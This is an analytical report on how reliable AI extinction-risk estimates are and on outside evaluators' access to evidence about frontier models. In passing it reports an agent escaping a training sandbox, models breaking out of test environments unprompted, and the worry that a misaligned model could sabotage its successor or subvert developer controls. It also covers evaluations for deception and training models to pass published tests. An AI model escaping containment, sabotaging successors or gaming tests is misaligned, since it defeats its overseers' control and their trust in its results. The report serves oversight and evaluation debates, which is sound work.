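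The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home one patient with a heart attack. Price criticised a *Nature* editorial for dismissing talk of existential risk as "fearmongering", arguing that anyone who wants to set aside a risk of that size needs very strong evidence.

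Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

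One objection is that someone could block any project by alleging a large enough catastrophe, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that it hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities are informative, which critics of AI forecasts deny. Few predictions of AI catastrophe are as specific as the warnings of *Challenger*'s engineers, who had designed the parts they were worried about and could point to a particular fault.

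Price and Cotra are easier to reconcile than they seem. A doctor can admit a patient with mild chest pain without lowering the standard for diagnosing a heart attack. Similarly, a government can investigate an AI risk, pay for tests and prepare for an emergency on weak evidence, while still requiring good evidence before it announces that a model is dangerous. Permanently capping AI would have much greater downsides, since it might delay medical treatments, and Price's principle does not show how much of that harm people should accept.

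### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would dispute several of these placements. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. If so, a more capable model is not an immediate emergency, and governments have time to regulate its uses as they do those of other technologies. The uncertainty might be just as great, but the decision would not be urgent, so the four-part formula would no longer apply.

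Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for uses of AI that an institution has to approve. A hospital, for example, can test a system for a year before letting it treat anyone. The argument works less well for harm that needs no such approval. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The escape did not depend on customers adopting the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better computer security is the ordinary remedy for such incidents, and they may be right about many of them.

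This dispute does not affect the score on a fixed test or the result of a laboratory trial with novices. Ordinary science can establish both, although the trial's result applies only to the models tested. It can also determine whether perplexity predicts dangerous abilities and how often a model's safeguards fail under known attacks. Such results may be enough to block a model's release, for instance if it readily helps novices make a weapon, but approving a release also requires a judgment about how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

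The probability of extinction is a factual matter, and wider participation would not change the answer. Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind an estimate, but they are unlikely to agree on a figure before governments and companies have to act. Even if they did agree, whether to adopt the cap would still be a choice. Specialists can tell people what the cap would probably prevent and what people would give up, but their expertise gives them no special claim to decide whether that trade is worthwhile.

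## Grading the quality of AI risk estimates, 2020–2026

People can assess the method behind an extinction probability even if they cannot check the probability itself. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 hazards that might end civilisation or the human species, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They evaluated the methods used to produce the estimates but did not try to judge which estimates were right.

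### Sixty-seven claims and ten methods

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence available), uncertainty (how well it handles what nobody knows), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it), and utility (how much its results help policymakers). The table gives their ratings for five of the methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
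|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple model based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

Every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion, because there was no large scientific model of AI catastrophe to adapt.

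However, a formula does not guarantee a better estimate. Two groups of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, using the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it spreads. Their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. A gap that large can arise if each of the two inputs differs by a factor of about 3,000.

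Beard and colleagues were most critical of how researchers later used the estimates. Researchers often repeated weak estimates when better ones existed. For example, they widely cited an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt that was higher than most others and that volcanologists often considered pessimistic. Several sources cited a 2006 working paper that its author never published and that is no longer online. Beard and colleagues thought experts often hid their uncertainty and reasoning to protect their reputations, because experts seem less credible when they admit doubt and can be proved wrong if they explain their reasoning.

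### Baum's reply and a column for quality

Seth Baum, in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, pointed out that many estimates combine two different probabilities:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(collapse or worse, given the event)

An analyst can study the chance of a nuclear war using near misses and the reliability of warning systems. Judging whether the survivors could rebuild requires knowledge of farming, trade and government, and an expert on missiles may know very little about these.

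Baum also found that the easier methods generally produced worse results, and argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between ease and quality but replied that researchers could easily improve on both. Their reply seems right, since adding a range and a paragraph of reasons to a number takes almost no effort.

A public database shows how hard it was to make people pay attention to the quality of estimates. Aird (2020), working with the research group Convergence Analysis, collected estimates of existential risk in a spreadsheet that anyone could comment on. The AI estimates range from 0.05 to 50 per cent, though they do not all describe the same outcome or period. One is from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

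The spreadsheet's "Subjective Quality Weighting" column has weights for most estimates of total risk from all causes, but none for estimates of AI risk. A survey at a 2008 conference has a weight of 10, a forecast from the website Metaculus has 3, and the others have 1. The spreadsheet doesn't use these weights to calculate its average risk per century, 18.2 per cent, which is an ordinary mean of the eight usable estimates. Applying them would only have changed the average to about 17.5 per cent. The 2008 survey was also an odd choice for the highest weight, because the researchers who ran it had advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

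### Hubinger's 10 per cent

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), so his estimate depends on what companies build next.

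Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, and that lawmakers and investors were now asking about odds that had previously interested mainly specialists.

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question specified a loss of human control. The survey did not limit its questions to the next ten years, so the figures are less similar than they look. Someone who expects a 10 per cent risk over several centuries is much less worried than Hubinger.

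### From the 2022 tournament to the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a more careful exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They worked in teams from June to October, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

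Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk, with medians of 0.24 per cent among experts and 0.088 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They may have scored well because they knew their colleagues, so the results may not show that better forecasters are less worried.

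By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters look particularly poor at predicting AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

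The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Someone can expect rapid progress in mathematics and still think people will keep control of AI.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts repeatedly. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, which is much less severe than extinction. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on the speed of AI progress:

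| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, higher than the 2026 panel's estimate even for rapid progress. The institute asked different people, so the lower estimate does not show that experts became less worried.

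The panel may have underestimated progress too. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. A single early success does not prove that 60 per cent was too low, but most people who expected success so soon would have given a higher figure.

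Outsiders also improved the panel's work. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers noticed a mistake in how it had presented answers about future AI progress, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. One of those readers was titotal, the critic who had found the errors in AI 2027's model.

Beard and colleagues recommended structured methods for AI, particularly the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a three-round Delphi study of AI risks conducted in late 2025. The method limits the pressure to conform, but it cannot supply evidence that none of the experts has.

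### The trial with 153 novices

Forecasters have also estimated the risk that AI will help someone start an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median annual risk of 0.3 per cent for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the researchers found that it already had. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

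An AI model that does well on a written test may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that used harmless materials to simulate steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

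Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

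AI seemed to help people get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but this estimate was also uncertain, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

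Forecasters were also wrong about the trial. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. They greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in general, and the trial did not show the predicted benefit of AI for completing the core tasks.

### Three estimates on one pedigree matrix

The matrix and scores below are illustrations made for this report, not published ratings. The criteria are adapted from the four that Dutch researchers used for pollution data.

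| Score | Proxy: how closely the evidence relates to the harm | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The harm itself | Large experiments or long records | Best practice, fixed in advance | Independent results for the same outcome |
| 3 | A very similar event | Small experiments or field data | Widely accepted | Independent results for a similar outcome |
| 2 | A related task or event | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, but disputed | Results that are not independent |
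| 1 | Weakly related | Informed guesses | Preliminary | Weak and indirect checks |
| 0 | No clear relation | Speculation | None stated | None |

The proxy criterion applies to the evidence, not to the wording of the question. Otherwise a pure guess would score 4 simply for being about extinction.

In NUSAP form, with the scores in the order of the table, the estimates are:

Hubinger: >10 : % chance of extinction, 2026–2036 : not stated : Low : (1,1,0,0)

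Tournament experts: 3 : % chance of extinction by 2100 : 0.25 to 12 : Low : (1,1,2,1)

Biology trial: 0.79 : ratio of completion rates, mid-2025 models : 0.24 to 2.62 : Medium : (2,4,4,1)

Hubinger gets 1 for proxy because the misbehaviour of current models and the lack of an alignment plan are only weakly related to extinction. He gets 1 for empirical basis because he knows the technology unusually well. He gets 0 for the rest because his post gave no method and nobody has checked his forecasts of this kind.

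The tournament experts were also guessing, but they had a better procedure. They score only 2 for method because answers to such questions can be very unstable. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of extinction risk changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether the question asked for a percentage or for odds. The spread of 0.25 to 12 per cent covers the middle half of the experts' answers, so it measures their disagreement and is not a confidence interval. Their score of 1 for validation comes from the resolved short-run questions. The 2026 panel would score about the same, since it also collected informed opinions.

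The biology trial gets full marks for its large controlled experiment and preregistered method. Its proxy score is only 2 because participants did separate, simplified tasks and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Its validation score is 1 because only very small studies had tried anything similar. It gets a "Medium" because its interval is wide and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

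Adding up the scores and dividing by 16 gives the strengths:

Hubinger: (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 16 = 0.13

Tournament experts: (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 16 = 0.31

Biology trial: (2 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 0.69

If another laboratory repeated the biology trial with the same models and got a similar result, the trial's validation score would rise to 4 and its strength to 14/16, or 0.88. Hubinger could double his estimate's strength without new evidence. If he published a step-by-step calculation with a range for each step, he might get 2 for method, which would raise the total to 4/16, or 0.25. The calculation would help critics challenge particular steps, but it would not necessarily bring his estimate closer to the truth.

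The strengths are also misleading if someone uses the estimates to answer the same question. As evidence about extinction, the biology trial would score 0 for proxy, because it did not study anything that could kill everyone. Its strength would still be 9/16, or 0.56, well above the tournament's. Averaging hides the zero, as it did with Dutch paint, so a reader should check for zeros before the total. A panel of raters would also be better than a single set of scores, though a one-point disagreement changes the strength by only 0.06.

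### Narayanan and Kapoor against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to giving these estimates any strength. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and none of them works for extinction by AI.

Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest on personal judgment. No past event is similar enough to predict from, as insurers predict car accidents from past accidents, and nobody has a tested theory of technology and government like the one physicists use to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact. Narayanan and Kapoor describe these judgments as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that the estimates of a cautious superforecaster and a worried expert in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

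Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record gives little reason to trust their estimates of rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of identifying the better one under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

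These figures are so large because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters predict different sets of events. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. If ε is the rival's floor of 0.01, the perfect forecaster's average advantage per question under the first scoring rule is about ε²/4, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is then:

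*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8 / ε² ≈ 108,000

Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and the others would not help tell the forecasters apart. A tournament of 1,000 very unlikely events could therefore detect the exaggeration, though it would be a lot of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about past events is stronger, because someone who is good at estimating the chance of a coup or a dam failure may have no idea how likely AI is to kill everyone.

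Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and some may quote a high number to show their commitment. These suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They justify this by placing the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI. This view about fairness does not affect the size of the risk.

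Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the misuse of a risk estimate is Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Experts express a vague fear as a number, which officials then reduce to a vague feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer experts to state the fear in words.

### Decisions imply probabilities

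Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, makes the main argument for publishing the estimates anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, but people seldom say how large. With published estimates, people can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and explain why.

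The point also applies to people who refuse to give a number. Suppose that delaying a new model would cost 10,000 lives, because some medicines would arrive later, but would halve the probability *p* that AI kills all eight billion people. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if:

*p* × 0.5 × 8,000,000,000 > 10,000, so *p* > 1 in 400,000

A government that rejects the delay because it considers the risk too small is acting as if *p* were below 1 in 400,000.

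This shows less than it seems to. The government may doubt that a delay would halve the risk, or may think it has no right to restrict people on such disputed grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust calculations like this one, which raise the same problem as Pascal's mugging. The decision shows only whether the government thinks *p* is above or below a threshold.

Some decisions require only knowing that a risk is above a certain threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and cannot be confident that humanity would survive it for long. That is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, without anyone having to choose between estimates of 3 and 10 per cent. Like Price's argument, it does not settle whether to accept a long pause.

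Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, so the two sides agree on quite a lot. But they add that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. The reader was right, because this claim is also a judgment about probability, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

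A pedigree score is useful because it lets people publish a number without pretending that it is well founded. An official who sees ">10%" beside (1,1,0,0) knows that it is an informed opinion and can ask what would improve it. The score does not supply a better number. It would be a mistake to multiply Hubinger's 10 per cent by his strength of 0.13 and conclude that the risk is about 1 per cent, because weak evidence means that the true risk could be much lower or much higher than 10 per cent. The official still has to decide what to do without knowing which.

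### Validation for an event that has never happened

Nobody could check an extinction estimate after an extinction, and if humanity survives, people learn surprisingly little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 0.1 per cent, and a reader thinks them equally credible. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the reader's confidence in the second forecaster should rise only slightly:

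0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53

But estimates of an unprecedented event can still have good indirect validation. No asteroid has caused human extinction, yet astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and have a tested theory relating an asteroid's size to its frequency and energy. An estimate of the chance of a very large impact might therefore deserve a 3.

Baum's formula helps to show how far AI is from this. Researchers can gather evidence about the formula's first probability, that an AI system will escape control, because models have already broken out of test environments without anyone asking them to. They can also check forecasts of smaller disasters. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such events occur, researchers can see whether forecasters expected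 them too early or too late.

There is no such record for the second probability, that an escape would kill everyone. Suppose an estimate of 1 per cent comes from a 50 per cent chance of a serious escape and a 2 per cent chance that the escape is fatal to humanity. Years of incident reports might establish the 50 per cent fairly accurately, but if the 2 per cent should really be 40 per cent, the total risk is 20 per cent. An extinction estimate would deserve a 3 only if forecasters had a tested theory of how small AI failures grow into large ones, comparable to the astronomers' theory of impacts. Without one, it can score above zero but probably not above 1. The tournament gets its 1 only because somebody made a check, and that check did not show which group's extinction estimate to believe.

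## Outside access to evidence about frontier models, 2023–2026

In 1993 Funtowicz and Ravetz pointed out that a company can turn a technically simple question into a post-normal one by keeping its research confidential. For example, a developer might find that a model explains how to make a toxin in 3 of 1,000 attempts. Counting those answers is applied science, and another laboratory could repeat the count in a day. But if the developer publishes only the words "low risk", outsiders have to argue about its honesty and their own right to know. The uncertainty is high only for the outsiders, since the developer's staff have the count. The outsiders also have no second source for the data, unlike the critics of the University of East Anglia.

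### What developers withhold

In most machine-learning research, people expect more disclosure when a claim matters more. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the opposite is often true of safety claims about frontier models in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference). They call this an "evidential inversion". The table summarizes their comparison.

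| Claim | Consequences | How well outsiders can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard image test | Low to moderate | High: code, model and test set |
| Score on a general-knowledge exam | Moderate | Moderate: often the questions |
| Share of harmful requests refused | High | Low: a summary figure |
| No dangerous help with weapons | Very high | Minimal: a description without the protocol |
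| Low overall risk to society | Shapes policy | Near zero: no traceable method |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, though they draw partly on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies scored an average of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap matters because a model trained on the prompts in a safety test may learn to refuse those prompts but few others.

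The index covers many kinds of disclosure, so its score of 40 does not measure how many safety claims outsiders can reproduce. Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation, since questions about biological weapons are more dangerous to publish than photographs. But this danger does not explain why developers so rarely publish the threshold they used or their reasons for choosing it.

Outsiders can be unable to repeat the tests even when a release is fairly open. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute wrote their own evaluations. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic still redacted key sections and relied substantially on internal methods.

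Academic papers have a related problem. Navaie's one-person pilot study found no independent checks in ten alignment papers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit of this type of interval is:

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 27.8%, where *z* = 1.96

As many as a quarter of such papers might cite an independent check. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, but only one met Navaie's standard for transparency. The researchers were apparently more willing to acknowledge possible errors than to provide the material others would need to check for them.

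Navaie describes the proposed code for safety research as a "post-normal science approach" because it invites "extended peers" to take part through public audits, community critique and attempts to break a system's safeguards. The code's first principle is transparency, without which these peers would have little to examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing began with models nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies, OpenAI reported that government institutes and private evaluators had tested early and final versions of its o3 model.

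Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor while still in internal use, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo gives the example of an attack that OpenAI's systems made on Hugging Face, an AI company, much earlier in development. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in it because it carries out such evaluations.

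In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

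OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered four organisations, each with its own task. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

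*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, gives the fullest public terms of outside access. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gets six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. It can read a model's raw reasoning and many transcripts. It can also ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

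Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. This reply is reasonable for a pilot, but Sam Altman had promised more in September.

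### Government institutes and state laws

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models after a summit in November 2023. Their advantages over private evaluators are that they do not need developers' money and may be able to use classified information about weapons. But they have mostly relied on developers to cooperate. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports evaluators' findings "where possible and relevant", but readers who see only a developer's summary cannot tell what it left out.

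State laws entitle the public to some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

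| Route | Who gets in | What they see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scheme | Six METR staff | Internal tools and non-public information | METR, but Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| OpenAI's scheme | Staff from four organisations | Selected models, tests and records, depending on the task | The evaluators, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Government institutes | Government testers | Models before release | Institutes publish some findings, and developers summarise others |
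| California and New York laws | Nobody | Published frameworks and reports | The developer, within legal limits |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Independent auditors | Evidence the auditors need | Depends on how the state applies the law |

A safety framework describes what a company plans to test and what it will do about the results. Anyone can use it to notice that the company has skipped a test, but nobody can judge whether a test was good without seeing how the company ran it. California also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can.

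### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside readers who see only a company's public statements can miss details in its private reports. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

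The public wording was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower number, such as 1.5. METR could notice this just by reading the figures, without a better theory of AI progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review seems to have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its comments on Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public report along the lines described in the second.

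However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR reported that almost nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The two assessments had different subjects, but the comparison suggests that evaluators who get closer to sensitive work may be able to publish less of what they learn.

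METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. More people should examine evidence this ambiguous, but readers who might have interpreted it differently have to take METR's judgment on trust.

That trust depends partly on METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges seems right about the authority. The social ties are also a weakness, but they did not stop METR from publishing criticism of Anthropic's August report.

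Funding raises a similar problem. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

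### Staff as sources

Evaluators can request only records they know about. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees' reports from inside a company and any documents they leak are "extended facts" in Funtowicz and Ravetz's sense.

Developers have sometimes made it hard for staff to speak out. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about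 were not yet regulated.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Its new protections do not cover employees without that responsibility, or reports made directly to the press.

Insiders' statements also vary in how useful they are as evidence. Outsiders could not test Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence was easier to check, because the company could refute it by producing a plan. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, and those who stay may own shares in the company, so general opinions from either group should count for little without details.

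OpenAI's embedded assessors can make only limited use of what employees tell them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo explains that it cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation makes sense because a careless remark may well be wrong, but it gives OpenAI some control over the source most likely to embarrass it. Apollo's main protection is that it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

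### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Malicious people could use, for example, a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. Details of a company's monitoring could also help an intruder avoid it, and a developer could train a model to pass a published test.

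These reasons apply to only some of the evidence. Publishing the number of prompts, the threshold, the scorers' qualifications and the margin of error would rarely help anyone make a weapon. Navaie compares AI developers with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

Anthropic said it made the October redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race between companies might welcome this, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. The public cannot tell which motive mattered more without seeing what Anthropic removed.

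One answer is to let outsiders examine the confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. It proposes four levels of assurance. Even the best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably benefit from such a system.

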